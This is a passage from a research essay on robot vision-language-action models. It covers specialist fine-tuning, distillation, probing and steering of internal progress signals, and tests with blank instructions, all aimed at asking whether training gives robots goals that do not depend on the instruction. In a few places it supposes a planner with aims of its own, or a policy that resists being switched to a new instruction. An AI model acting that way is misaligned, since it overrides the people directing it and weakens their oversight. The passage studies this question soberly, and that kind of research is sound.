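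The weak point is the part that the specialists share. If the base model fails to notice glass doors, fine-tuning on coffee, laundry and boxes is unlikely to correct it, and all three specialists may drive the robot into the same door. Twenty copies that pass their tests are therefore much weaker evidence than twenty independently built systems would be. (The reverse is useful, though. A fault in one copy is a good reason to check the others.)

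Testing each copy alone also misses problems that arise when one copy takes over from another. Rui and colleagues' household skills worked well from clean starting positions but badly when a program chained them together. Handoffs can also create hazards, as when a cooking specialist leaves a hot pan on the counter and the wiping specialist has never encountered one there.

The component that picks the next skill has to prevent such combinations. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind planner that interprets the user's request, directs the VLA, tracks progress and retries failed steps over several minutes. The company also introduced a benchmark that measures whether the planner refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when uncertain.

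This arrangement makes oversight easier, because engineers can log and read the planner's calls, whereas a joint policy selects its skills somewhere inside the network. But it also means that a cross-task drive would matter most in the planner. An adapter that runs for 30 seconds and stops has little opportunity to pursue anything across tasks, while the planner stays active from one task to the next and chooses what happens in each. A set of narrow specialists could therefore still behave as a unified agent if the planner had aims of its own.

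### Is a copy really narrower?

A coffee specialist that could do nothing except make coffee would be reassuring. Whether fine-tuning produces one depends on the method.

In *Simple Recipe Works*, a VLA's success rate on held-out tasks fell from 51.5% to 1.1% after it imitated demonstrations of five tasks in the spatial suite, even though the held-out tasks use the same bowl and plate, with the bowl starting in a different place. RL with an adapter instead raised the rate from 51.5% to 57.1%. These policies learned five tasks in a row, so they are only indirect evidence about a copy that learns one. In MolmoSpaces, however, RL on a single task pushed success on unseen objects below the base model's.

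In theory, an RL specialist should remain mostly the base model. A success-or-failure reward provides at most one bit per attempt, so 10,240 attempts provide at most 10,240 bits, a little over one kilobyte. A demonstration provides information at every step. An adapter of 100 million weights can hold far more information than the rewards provide, which is how *Simple Recipe Works* explains why LoRA reduces performance so little in RL. A kilobyte can still change behaviour a great deal if it changes which existing skill an instruction triggers, but it is probably much too little to teach a new set of skills.

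Failing a test doesn't prove that a skill is gone, either. The weights may still hold most of it even though the instruction no longer triggers it. To find out, researchers could retrain the specialist on a handful of demonstrations of an old task and see whether it learns faster than a network that never had the skill. A separate adapter or RL-token controller leaves the base model intact, so switching off the addition restores the original policy. A developer who wants a narrow robot should restrict the instructions and movements that the system accepts rather than rely on the model to forget its other skills.

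The copies could inherit aims in the same way. If pre-training had produced a cross-task drive, each copy would start with it, and practice at making coffee might remove it only where it interfered with that task. Using separate copies therefore can't rule out a drive inherited from the base model, but it does prevent one that forms during RL because experience from several tasks updates the same weights.

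### What companies offer

Physical Intelligence and Google both offer a general model and a way to specialise it. When Physical Intelligence released the weights of π0, the predecessor of π0.5, it included versions fine-tuned for a few simple tasks and expected most users to fine-tune the model on data from their own robots.

Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a hosted version of this in October. Customers upload data, start a fine-tuning run on the company's computers, and run the resulting model over the internet. They test it on the robot and use its failures to decide which demonstrations to collect next. This cycle uses only imitation learning, with no RL. One early user, Almond, took four days to get its two-armed robot to smooth the edges of spacers that go into the robot itself. Another, Actor, fills dump trucks using a wheel loader with nobody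 in its cab. Some early users had trouble with network connections.

Google's offer is narrower. Parada says a VLA small enough to run on the robot can adapt to a new two-armed body within a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. In July 2026, Google made its planner generally available but limited its VLAs to early-access partners. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a more capable VLA in November.

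In these cases a specialist usually means a model for one customer's robot and application, which may include several tasks, so it can be broader than the single-task copies in the experiments. The general models are also improving. Physical Intelligence describes π0.7, from April 2026, as a step change in generalisation, and better generalists could reduce the need for fine-tuning. It is also too early to call any of this settled commercial practice. Two weeks after the hosted service opened, Dina (2026) reported in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* that the company still had no revenue.

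## What happens when specialists are merged back into one model?

A developer can train a specialist for each task by RL, then merge the specialists into a single policy by distillation, which trains one model (the student) to reproduce the behaviour of others (its teachers). Each RL run stays small, and the finished robot doesn't need a router to choose among specialists. Like a policy trained by RL on all the tasks jointly, the student uses the same weights for every task, but its training never maximises reward over those tasks. If it still behaves like a jointly trained policy, then good behaviour across many tasks doesn't show that a policy has learned one objective.

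Two earlier methods distilled specialists through recordings. RLDG, from 2024, trains an RL expert for each task and fine-tunes a generalist on recordings of the experts. PLD, from 2025, lets the generalist start a task and has a small RL-trained controller take over where the generalist tends to fail. Its recordings therefore include recoveries from the kinds of trouble the generalist gets into.

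### How π0.7 absorbs the RL specialists

Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, applied the idea to a general-purpose VLA with about 5 billion weights. They trained it on demonstrations from many robots, videos of people, and attempts that earlier models had made during evaluation. They also included the attempts that the π∗0.6 specialists made during RL on espresso, laundry and boxes. Training maximises

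average over the data of log π(a | o, C)

This is the imitation formula used for π0.5, except that the instruction ℓ has become a longer prompt, C. There is no reward term.

Much of this data shows robots failing or working slowly, and a model that copied it indiscriminately would learn to do the same. The prompt therefore includes labels describing how each attempt went.

| Label | Meaning in training | Setting when the robot runs |
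|---|---|---|
| Speed | Length of the attempt, to the nearest 500 time steps | Shorter than about 85% of attempts at that task |
| Quality | A human annotator's score from 1 to 5 | 5 |
| Mistake | Whether the robot made a mistake in this stretch | False |

A typical prompt might be to peel vegetables with a speed of 8,000 steps, which is 160 seconds at 50 commands per second. Training drops all three labels from 15% of the examples, so the model can also act without them. As with RECAP's "positive" label, engineers can then compare the model's predictions with and without the labels and exaggerate the difference.

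Reward plays a larger part in this scheme than the formula suggests. For a successful attempt, the speed label is roughly RECAP's return without the minus sign. π0.7 therefore learns which movements go with high returns and which go with low ones, and the engineers request a high return. Its training does not favour high returns over low ones.

π0.7, the single model, matched the RL specialists' success rates on their own tasks without fine-tuning, and it completed more per hour on diverse laundry and box building. It can outperform the specialists partly because its speed label can be set to a pace they reached only on their better attempts. Ai and colleagues also credit the data from less successful attempts, which exposes the model to a wider range of situations. The comparison isn't a clean test of distillation, though, because π0.7 also has a newer design and was trained on much more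 data than the specialists.

Two ablations help to narrow this down. The researchers trained one version of the model without data from autonomous evaluations and another without speed, quality or mistake labels. Both did worse than the full model on all the specialists' tasks, especially in output per hour. The robots' own attempts therefore matter, but the first ablation removed every autonomous evaluation episode, not just those from the RL runs, so it doesn't show how much the specialists contributed.

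In a further experiment on folding T-shirts and shorts, Ai and colleagues ranked human demonstrations by quality and speed, then trained models on the top 30%, 50%, or 80%, or on all of them. Models trained with the labels kept improving as lower-ranked demonstrations were added, but without the labels, more data could make the model worse.

### Learning from a teacher while making one's own mistakes

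A student trained on recordings of experts may miss a grasp by a centimetre and end up in a situation that no expert encountered, where it has nothing to copy. On-policy distillation addresses this by letting the student act and then computing what the teacher would have done in the same situation.

Lv, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-MOPD*, used it to combine several teachers. The student, a π0.5 model, starts with one demonstration of each LIBERO task. It attempts the tasks, and the instruction determines which frozen teacher provides the corrections. Since these models produce movements by gradually removing noise, the researchers compare student and teacher at every step of that process:

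loss = average of ‖student's denoising step − teacher's denoising step‖²

The teacher provides a target for every action chunk, so a failed attempt is as usable as a successful one. GRPO, by contrast, needs at least some successes.

Mean success on LIBERO rose from 75.4% to 98.9%, slightly above the teachers' 98.5%. Matching only the finished movements gave 98.2%, so the finer comparison added little. On three simulated two-armed tasks, success rose from 73.0% to 89.3%, against 94.0% for the RL-trained teachers. On a real arm, it rose from 70% to 90%, though the teachers there had learned by imitation.

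Lv and colleagues also ran GRPO on all the LIBERO tasks jointly, from the same starting model and with the same number of attempts per update. After 400 updates it had reached 82.6%, compared with 97.6% for distillation. This gap doesn't make a strong case for training specialists first, because the teachers weren't really separate specialists. For three of the four suites, the teacher was one model that had already trained on many tasks together with PPO. The fourth teacher was the same model after 120 more steps on the long tasks. Joint RL had therefore supplied much of the skill that the student copied, and the comparison leaves out that earlier training. It shows something less surprising, that copying a good policy is faster than discovering one by GRPO from a weak start.

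*Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Flow-Based Vision-Language-Action Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used teachers that differed more. Each had specialised in one simulated benchmark: LIBERO, Meta-World, or CALVIN, where the robot must carry out five instructions in a row. The study compared one student trained by all three teachers with students trained by a single teacher, and every student had the same number of attempts per benchmark. The table shows success rates as percentages.

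| Benchmark | Starting model | One teacher | Three teachers | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 53.2 | 70.7 | 75.7 | 98.0 |
| Meta-World | 38.0 | 48.0 | 60.6 | 76.2 |
| CALVIN, all five | 39.5 | 64.0 | 72.9 | 86.8 |

When CALVIN's errors counted double, the shared student closed 50 to 71% of the gap to the specialists and beat the single-teacher students everywhere. With equal weights, it finished 2.6 points behind on LIBERO.

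On LIBERO's ten long tasks, doubling the weight on CALVIN unexpectedly helped more than doubling the weight on LIBERO. Success was 17.4% with equal weights, 26.2% with double weight on LIBERO, and 46.4% with double weight on CALVIN. The splitting argument doesn't apply here, because these students had trained for only 80 updates and were still far from the optimum. The result is also a reason not to read a training weight as a preference, since doubling the weight on CALVIN did not lead the student to sacrifice LIBERO. Practice on long sequences may have helped with other long tasks.

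### Distilling the critic's rankings

All these students learn from a teacher's actions. *Beyond Policy Patches* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) also uses the teacher's critic, which might seem a better way to pass on an objective.

The teachers are small controllers of the RL-token kind, each trained for one difficult phase of a job, such as pushing a peg into a socket. When these controllers took over at the right moments, the robot succeeded in every trial, but it moved jerkily. The researchers then fine-tuned the VLA on ten recordings of a two-armed peg insertion. Success fell to 60%, and the VLA reproduced the jitter along with the useful corrections.

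They replaced the recorded actions with fresh suggestions. In each situation, the specialist proposes eight action chunks and its critic scores them. The student learns from all eight, with weights

wᵢ ∝ exp[(Qᵢ − mean of Q) / (0.1 × standard deviation of Q)]

where Qᵢ is the critic's score for chunk i. For a smaller invented example, suppose four chunks score 0.80, 0.78, 0.70 and 0.60. The mean is 0.72 and the standard deviation about 0.079. The best chunk gets 93% of the weight, the second gets 7%, and the others get almost none. Small differences in score can therefore have a large effect on what the student learns.

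On the peg task, training the student on one new suggestion from the specialist instead of the recorded action raised success from 60% to 66.7%. Using eight equally weighted suggestions raised it to 76.7%, and weighting them with the critic raised it to 90%. Success reached 100% after another ten attempts in which the student controlled the robot and the specialist only provided targets. On six real tasks, the resulting VLAs each succeeded in all 30 trials, with 30 to 68% less jerk than the specialists. The finished robot runs without the specialists or their critics.

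The weighting rule compares the critic's scores only within a group, as GRPO does, which removes information about how promising the situation is or how much is at stake. Only a ranking of the available movements for this position and phase remains. The critics don't share a larger objective either. Each learns from a reward for completing its own phase, and success or failure later in the job doesn't change that reward.

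Jiang and colleagues report results separately for each task. Their experiments therefore show more clearly that merging works for specialists in different phases of one task than for specialists in different tasks. Packing groceries, for example, has three difficult phases, including grasping a tube of crisps and getting it through the opening of a floppy bag.

### Ten objects and one hand

Lee, Heo and Yang (2026) compared joint RL with distillation more directly in *UniDex-ViTac*, although their policies receive no written instructions and so aren't VLAs. A simulated robot hand had to grasp an object, lift it at least 20 centimetres and hold it for three seconds. They trained ten specialists with PPO, one per object, for 1,000 updates each. They also trained one policy on all ten objects for 10,000 updates, with the same reward and network settings.

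The specialists averaged 94.3% success, while joint RL ended at 56.0%. A generalist that imitated 10,000 successful recordings of the specialists reached 68.3%. (The figure for joint RL comes from the end of its training and the others from a separate evaluation, so the 12-point lead over joint RL is approximate.)

Imitation did better here despite having less information. The specialists and the joint RL policy received the object's exact position, its mass and friction, the contact forces, and a human motion to follow. The generalist received only what a real robot could sense: a 3D point cloud from a camera, the positions of its joints and fingertips, and whether each of its four fingertips was touching something.

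Missing information probably accounts for some of the 26-point gap between the generalist and the specialists. Without any contact information, the generalist's success fell to 55.5%. But a version given the object's identity and exact position, also without contact information, reached only 53.4%. So knowing where the object is wasn't enough, and copying successful recordings may itself have lost part of the skill. Success also fell much more on some objects than on others, from 97.6% to 94.0% on a bleach bottle but from 94.8% to 48.0% on a mug.

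Zang and colleagues used joint RL to train one VLA on 130 LIBERO tasks, so the hand result doesn't show that joint RL can't cope with ten objects. Their model had already learned from demonstrations, whereas the hand used a network trained from scratch to learn corrections to a human motion. The hand result suggests only that separate RL followed by copying can be easier than joint RL, even when the final policy has to work with poorer sensors.

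### Two routes to the same behaviour

Multi-teacher distillation has its own single formula covering all the tasks:

L = Σ p(c) · [average difference between the student and teacher c, under instruction c]

The distillation objective splits into one term per task, like the joint RL objective J. If the student can observe everything its teachers can and has enough capacity, it does best by copying teacher c exactly under instruction c. If every teacher is also optimal for its task, the student maximizes J.

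The two routes can therefore produce the same behaviour on the training tasks, even though only one maximises reward over all the tasks. Real policies don't match perfectly, but π0.7's results suggest that they can come fairly close. A robot that is good at espresso, laundry and boxes could have come from either route, so its competence is very weak evidence of a unified objective.

It remains possible that the student acquires an objective anyway. There are two reasonable views of this.

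On one view, a student that copies a teacher's behaviour learns the movements that the teacher's reward shaped, but not the objective itself. The jitter in the peg experiment supports this. The student reproduced it even though it did nothing for the task, as one would expect from a system that copies actions without having inferred their purpose. π0.7's need for labels is further evidence. When Ai and colleagues mixed good and bad folding without labelling them, the model didn't reliably settle on the good folding by itself.

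Lv and colleagues improved the student on LIBERO's spatial suite using that suite's teacher, then tested it on the object suite, where its success rate fell from 95.6% to 82.4%. In their main experiment, the same teacher covered both suites and scored 99.2% on the object suite. If they used that teacher here too, the student copied it on one set of tasks without acquiring its competence at another. The drop shrank to 3 points when a frozen copy of the starting model also served as a teacher on the object tasks. Still, the student could in principle have acquired a general objective of succeeding at tasks while losing the skills needed to achieve it.

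The other view is that merging could give the student a common core of tendencies that no reward trained into it directly. Suppose that 100 specialist teachers all hurry, try again after a missed grasp, and keep objects away from the edge of the table. A student with limited capacity could save room by learning each of these tendencies once instead of 100 times. It might then show them under instructions that none of its teachers received.

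The best evidence for something like this is π0.7's performance on unfamiliar robots. Ai and colleagues had it fold shirts with two large industrial arms, for which they had no laundry data. On the smaller robots in the training data, people often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table. On the large arms, π0.7 grasped the cloth from directly above, which suited those arms better. It succeeded in 80% of attempts, about the same as expert human operators folding shirts with these arms for the first time (80.6%). Replaying the old movements would not have produced this grasp, so the model had apparently learned something about the result those movements were meant to achieve.

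But in that test, a separate model also gave π0.7 generated images of what the scene should look like a few seconds later, so part of the goal came from outside the policy. The new grasp may also have recombined known skills, since π0.7 had used the large arms for other jobs. According to its announcement of the model, *π0.7* (2026), Physical Intelligence searched its data for the origin of another new skill, loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. It found two of its own episodes in which a robot closed an air fryer, along with some from a public dataset. The robot still needed step-by-step instructions to do the job well.

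More importantly, the most obvious thing good teachers have in common is that they follow the instruction. A student that learned this would pursue goals flexibly, but each goal would still come from the instruction. In the earlier formula for a policy's score, the student would have a richer q (the part that depends on the instruction) but no u (the part that doesn't). Habits such as hurrying or avoiding the table's edge are better candidates for u, and distillation could plausibly pass them on, but it is much less clear whether the student would go out of its way to keep to them.

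π0.7 is an awkward case for the second view because many of its teachers were bad. The data include slow attempts, failures and sloppy folding, each with a matching label. What all these examples have in common isn't success but agreement with the description in the prompt. If the model has learned this properly, then changing "Quality: 5" to "Quality: 1" should make it fold badly. If it continued to fix its mistakes and fold neatly, that would suggest a preference for good work that doesn't come from the prompt, though it could also mean that the model had just learned to ignore the label. Ai and colleagues always set quality to 5 when running the robot, so their results don't distinguish these possibilities.

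A more direct test would be to train 20 specialists with the same small bonus for something irrelevant to their tasks, such as leaving a blue block on the left side of the table, and then distil them into one student. Researchers would give this student instructions that none of its teachers had received, and compare it with a second student whose teachers had each had a different bonus. If only the first student moved the block to the left, the shared tendency would have survived distillation. Putting an obstacle in the block's usual path would help show whether the student had inherited a habit or something closer to a goal.

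## Does the policy carry a value signal of its own?

A robot usually runs without the critic that scored its policy in training, and a policy trained by imitation never had one. The policy network might still contain its own estimate of how well a task is going. Researchers can read something like such an estimate from the internal activity of π0.5's network, but it is much less clear whether this signal affects the robot's movements.

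### Reading progress with a linear probe

Inside a VLA, each layer turns the current images, instruction and joint positions into long lists of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers that researchers fit to predict something they already know:

reading = w · z + b

Here z is the list of activations at one layer, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. Fitting the probe leaves the network unchanged. Researchers keep the probe simple because a more powerful one could compute the answer from other information in the activations, even if the network had not computed it.

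Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, fitted probes to a copy of π0.5 that had learned ten simulated tasks from demonstrations, such as putting a piece of fruit on a plate. The probes had to predict task progress, defined as the fraction of the demonstration still to come:

τ = 1 − t/T

where t is the current time step and T is the length of the demonstration. The label therefore starts at 1 and falls to 0 at the finish. The best probe reached an R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

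Two controls suggest that the network's own processing made progress easier to decode. Probes did far worse with shuffled progress labels, so their flexibility alone doesn't explain the fit. On new episodes of one task, a probe on the activations reached 0.81, while a probe on the raw observations failed completely.

### How close progress is to value

With the espresso reward of −1 per time step, the return from step t of a successful attempt is −(T − t). Dividing by T gives −(1 − t/T), the negative of the progress label. *VICTR* (2026), which trains a separate network to estimate progress, uses the same connection but adds 1 so that progress runs from 0 to 1.

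But the label leaves out the risk of failure and how long each task takes, both of which a value function can include. Every demonstration succeeded, so a robot with a firm grip on a cup and one whose grip is slipping both get 0.5 halfway through, provided that both finish the job. RECAP's rescaled values also leave out how long each task takes.

The probe may also be measuring only time. Its input is the activations from a single moment, so it can't measure elapsed time directly, but it could have learned what scenes usually look like at each stage of a demonstration. If the robot fumbles for ten seconds, the label keeps falling even though the task is no closer to completion. *VICTR* avoids elapsed time as a training target for this reason.

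Failed attempts help here, because time passes in them without the job getting done. In a follow-up, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, fitted a probe to successful attempts only and used it as an alarm:

alarm score = probe's reading − (1 − t / usual length)

If the robot is stuck, the reading stays high while the expected value falls, so the score rises. In one simulated comparison, a randomly chosen failure set off a stronger alarm than a randomly chosen success 93% of the time. On a real arm with six tasks, the equivalent figure for individual moments was 78%. The alarm did worse than chance at detecting spilled coffee beans, perhaps because a few beans take up so little of the image.

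These figures probably overstate the probe's performance somewhat. The formula includes elapsed time, so an attempt that runs far beyond the usual length gets a high alarm score whatever the probe's output. Keeping the formula and changing the network is a more informative test. With activations from PaliGemma, the vision-language model from which π0.5 was built, the simulated score was 0.88 instead of 0.93. Robot training therefore seems to have improved the signal, but much of the alarm's performance didn't depend on that training.

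### Where the signal comes from

In the same comparison, the probes predicted progress on successful attempts with an R² of 0.69 for PaliGemma and 0.83 for the fine-tuned π0.5. PaliGemma, which was trained only on images and text, apparently represents much of what distinguishes a half-finished task from a finished one.

The earlier study by Bhardwaj and colleagues also tested π0.5 after its general robot training but before fine-tuning on the ten tasks. The probe did about as well on this version as on the fine-tuned one, and clearly better than on PaliGemma. So general robot training strengthened the signal and fine-tuning added little. All of this training was imitation, so a policy can acquire something that resembles a value function without RL or any reward.

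Does the network represent progress in the same way for different tasks? Bhardwaj and colleagues fitted a single probe to some of the ten tasks and tested it on the others. (The policy had trained on all ten, so the held-out tasks were new only to the probe.)

The best R² on tasks left out of the probe's training data was 0.39 when the probe was trained on one task and about 0.85 when it was trained on eight. The average R² across choices of training tasks was much lower, rising from about 0.05 with one task to 0.37 with three and then levelling off. Some combinations did worse than always guessing the mean. The tasks do seem to share a common direction for progress, but whether a probe finds it depends heavily on which tasks it is trained on.

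A value signal should also depend on the instruction, since moving a pear to the plate isn't progress if the robot has to move the apple. When the researchers changed the fruit named in the instruction but kept the images the same, the 0.95 probe's output hardly changed. That probe used the first of 18 layers in the language-model part of the network, where images and text have had little chance to mix. It appears to measure how far along the scene looks, regardless of the instruction.

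They then trained a new probe at a middle layer, adding examples with swapped instructions, each labeled "no progress yet". This probe responded correctly to the swap, but its R² on ordinary instructions was only 0.33. Part of the drop comes from the added labels, which are a rough guess at progress on a task that nobody was attempting. The probe might also have learned to detect that the fruit in the gripper isn't the one in the instruction, which isn't the same as estimating progress. Still, the middle layers contain information that depends on both the scene and the instruction, as a value signal must.

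This is decent evidence for a shared representation, but not for a shared drive. A common direction for "this job is nearly done" contains no preference between jobs and no reason to start one, much as the percentage bar on a file download works the same way for every file without influencing which files people download.

### Pushing on the signal

Information that a probe can read may play no part in producing the robot's movements. A network may encode the colour of the tablecloth without using it, and a probe would find it all the same. Steering tests for use by changing the activations while the network runs. The smallest change that shifts a probe's reading by a chosen amount is a push along the probe's own weights:

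new z = z + (desired change / ‖w‖²) · w

For example, suppose a tiny network has two activations, 0.10 and 0.05, and the probe's weights are 3 and 4, with b = 0. The reading is 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50, so half the job is left. To lower it to 0.30, the formula multiplies each weight by 0.2/25 = 0.008 and subtracts the result from the matching activation, leaving 0.076 and 0.018. The new reading is 0.228 + 0.072 = 0.30.

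Bhardwaj and colleagues did this at the first layer, moving the reading ahead by a fifth of the task. They reasoned that if the policy used the signal, its movements should resemble those a fifth of the task later in the demonstration, but the movements stayed far from those. Separate probes at the 17 later layers also found no change in progress. The researchers concluded that progress can be read but not steered, though they described their test as narrow because it tried one direction at one layer with one strength.

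The unchanged readings at later layers are a serious limitation, because they suggest that the push didn't alter the network's later estimates of progress. The experiment therefore can't show how the robot would have moved if it had. The test is also hard to pass. Even a robot that uses an estimate of progress for other purposes, such as deciding whether to retry a grasp, should not start lowering the pear onto the plate when the camera shows it still lying on the table.

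The push may also have been in the wrong direction. Suppose two activations both track progress. The probe relies on the first because it is less noisy, while the layers that produce movements use only the second. Pushing along the probe's weights would then mainly change the first, and the robot would move as before even though its movements depend on progress.

Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, found this in OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA. On a task with two mugs and two plates, they could read the mugs' positions fairly well with ordinary probes. They then pushed the activations along a probe's direction to try to bring the white mug closer to its plate. The mug typically ended up about 11 millimetres farther from the plate than after an equal push in the opposite direction.

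Accounting for how the network's final part converts activations into movements gave a better direction. A push of the same size along this direction brought the mug about 12 millimetres closer. In 138 of 140 test situations, spanning seven quantities, pushing this way moved the quantity steadily in the intended direction. A failed push along a probe's weights is therefore weak evidence that a network does not use what the probe measures.

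### Directions that do change behaviour

Plain probe directions sometimes work very well, though. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) used the same formula on π0.5, pushing only when a probe's reading left a target range and only as far as needed to bring it back. They fitted the probes to a small set of ordinary attempts and didn't retrain the policy. The table shows how often the robot did what they wanted, in simulation for the first task and on a real arm for the others.

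| Desired behaviour | Ordinary policy | Reworded instruction | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle by its base | 28% | 40% | 73% |
| Grasp a full coffee mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 74% |
| Pick a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 100% |
| Pick a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 100% |

These results make the failure with progress slightly more informative, because the same kind of push, in the same vision-language part of the same model, can determine which object the robot picks up. Perhaps progress matters less to π0.5's movements than the choice of object does. But Buurmeijer and colleagues intervened at a middle layer, and Bhardwaj and colleagues tried only the first layer, so the results aren't closely comparable.

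The effect of an intervention can depend heavily on where researchers make it. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. They looked for features whose activity changed at events such as grasping and releasing, then switched off one feature at a time.

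Switching off a top-ranked feature in π0.5's vision-language part lowered average success by less than three percentage points. Doing the same in the action expert usually lowered success from 96% to almost zero. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports that the vision-language part selects the goal and the action expert generates the movement, which is consistent with these results.

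The features that the robot can't work without seem to be tied to movements its tasks share, rather than to a central value signal. Switching off a feature that Jin and colleagues had selected for one task did almost the same damage to other tasks in the suite. Gentler changes support this. Amplifying one feature by half made the robot lift a bowl about 6 centimetres higher, and amplifying another on a different task added about 7 centimetres, but the robot still succeeded every time.

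The earliest of these studies, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025), steered policies without fitting any probes. It found parts of the network that favour words such as "fast", "slow" or "up", and forced them to be active. It calls these parts "value vectors", a term unrelated to value functions. In simulation, OpenVLA's arm moved about 28% farther on average with the "fast" parts active than with the "slow" parts active. On a real arm running another VLA, activating the "slow" or "low" parts clearly changed the movement, but with the "fast" or "high" parts active, the movement looked much like that of the ordinary policy.

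The directions that change behaviour in these four studies encode speed, height, position, distance, grasp type and choice of object, but none encodes an estimate of how well the task is going.

Steering shows that a VLA could accommodate something like u, the instruction-independent term in a policy's score for an action. If an engineer left the "low" direction switched on permanently, the robot would tend to move low whatever its instruction. But the engineer would have added that habit, so it doesn't suggest that training creates one.

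### The same policy before and after RL

All the models in the probing and steering experiments above had learned by imitation, so those experiments can't show what RL adds. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) compares π0.5 policies that had learned a benchmark by imitation with versions trained further with PPO, and examines what changed in the action expert.

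Some of π0.5's weights only adjust the action expert for the current denoising step. These "timestep modules" make up 28% of the action expert. Their only input is the step number, so they receive no information about the images, the instruction or the robot's progress.

Oh and colleagues built hybrids that kept the RL changes in one part of the action expert and restored the imitation weights in the other. The table shows success rates as percentages.

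| Benchmark | Imitation only | After RL | RL changes in timestep modules only | RL changes everywhere else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO (three suites) | 87.7 | 96.5 | 95.1 | 90.5 |
| ManiSkill | 42.2 | 89.1 | 87.5 | 49.4 |
| Meta-World | 42.8 | 69.2 | 69.6 | 54.6 |
| CALVIN | 61.8 | 87.7 | 87.0 | 62.7 |

For π0.5, nearly all of the improvement survives in modules that can't see the scene. This is awkward for the idea that RL builds a new value signal into the policy. An estimate of how well things are going has to change when the robot drops the cup, and these modules produce the same output whether it drops the cup or not. They could at most change how the rest of the network uses signals that were already there. (The result doesn't hold for every VLA. In GR00T N1.5, a model from Nvidia, RL raised LIBERO success from 54% to 90%, and neither hybrid kept more than a fifth of the gain.)

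There is some evidence for signals of that older kind. The most distinctive change RL made to the modules was in a set of numbers that they add to the action expert's activations. Oh and colleagues measured how far the activations pointed in the direction of this change, averaged this over each attempt, and used the average to predict whether the attempt had succeeded. They fitted the predictor on some tasks and tested it on others.

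For the imitation policies, the measure ranked a success above a failure about 99% of the time on the three LIBERO suites and ManiSkill, and 74% of the time on Meta-World. After RL, the figure rose to 90% on Meta-World but fell from 99% to 68% on LIBERO's goal suite. So information about success was present before RL, and RL didn't consistently make it easier to read. Because the measure averages over the whole attempt, its accuracy may come partly from detecting failures that have already happened, which is easier than predicting them.

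Pushing activations towards their average in successful attempts raised the RL policies' success rates by a further 2 to 4 points, while random pushes of the same size did not help. This is evidence of an effect on behaviour, which the progress probe did not provide. But the push may correct the movements directly, without acting through an estimate of success.

RL can make some information inside a network easier to read with probes. *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026) probed vision-language models at 11 points during RL on simple games and similar tasks. Probes of the language layers became more accurate as training went on, while probes of the vision encoder mostly stayed level. However, these probes read the state of the game, and the models don't control robots.

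A cross-task drive could still exist in the timestep modules. Their adjustment is the same under every instruction, as u requires. On Meta-World, a single set of adjustments improved average performance across many tasks, so some part of it must be generally useful. But the adjustment acts on activations that already depend on the instruction, so it could make the robot better at whatever task it is given without favouring any particular outcome.

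Another experiment makes it less likely that RL mainly adds a general drive to succeed. Oh and colleagues trained ten policies, one for each task in the LIBERO suite where the robot always puts a bowl on a plate, and compared the adjustments RL made. The adjustments varied, whereas they should have been much alike if RL mainly strengthened one drive. Tasks with similar adjustments also tended to benefit from practice on the same other tasks, with an average correlation of 0.50. This is what one would expect if RL refined skills that some of the tasks share more than others.

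## What does the policy do when the instruction is missing, wrong or changed?

A cross-task drive should be easiest to see when the instruction doesn't determine what the robot should do. Researchers have given VLAs blank instructions, gibberish, requests that don't match the scene's usual task, and new requests while the arm was moving. A policy should respond differently to these tests depending on whether it is a bundle of services, an agent with a drive, or a set of habits.

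| Instruction | Bundle of services | Cross-task drive | Scene-driven habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank or nonsense | Stops, or guesses a likely task | Brings about the same outcome in every scene | Does whatever this scene usually called for |
| Names an unusual task | Attempts the new task | Complies unless the task conflicts with the drive | Does the usual task anyway |
| Replaced midway | Switches | Resists if switching threatens the outcome | Continues whatever the arm seems to be doing |

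A drive and a habit can look the same in any one scene, but a drive favours the same outcome in every scene, while habits vary with the surroundings.

### Blank and nonsensical instructions

Grant and colleagues tested blank instructions in a study of five VLAs and more than 420,000 attempts. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which each model completed the scene's intended task in three LIBERO suites, first with the correct instruction and then with none.

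| Model | Objects vary | Bowl's location varies | Fixed layout, goals vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 91 → 32 | 91 → 55 | 93 → 6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 → 96 | 92 → 58 | 98 → 12 |
| X-VLA | 100 → 60 | 98 → 48 | 94 → 10 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93 → 70 | – | 97 → 0 |
| SmolVLA | 89 → 0 | – | – |

In the fixed-layout suite, ten tasks share one scene, so a policy that did the same task every time would succeed in about 10% of attempts. Without an instruction, none of the models does much better than that. When the scene shows which task to do, most of the models keep much of their success rate even without an instruction.

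Grant and colleagues conclude that four of the five models rely less on the instruction than on the images whenever the scene alone reveals the goal. SmolVLA appears to be the exception, but a version trained on the Meta-World benchmark succeeded on 82% of easy tasks without an instruction, compared with 85% with one. The difference between SmolVLA and the other models may therefore come from how a particular set of weights was trained.

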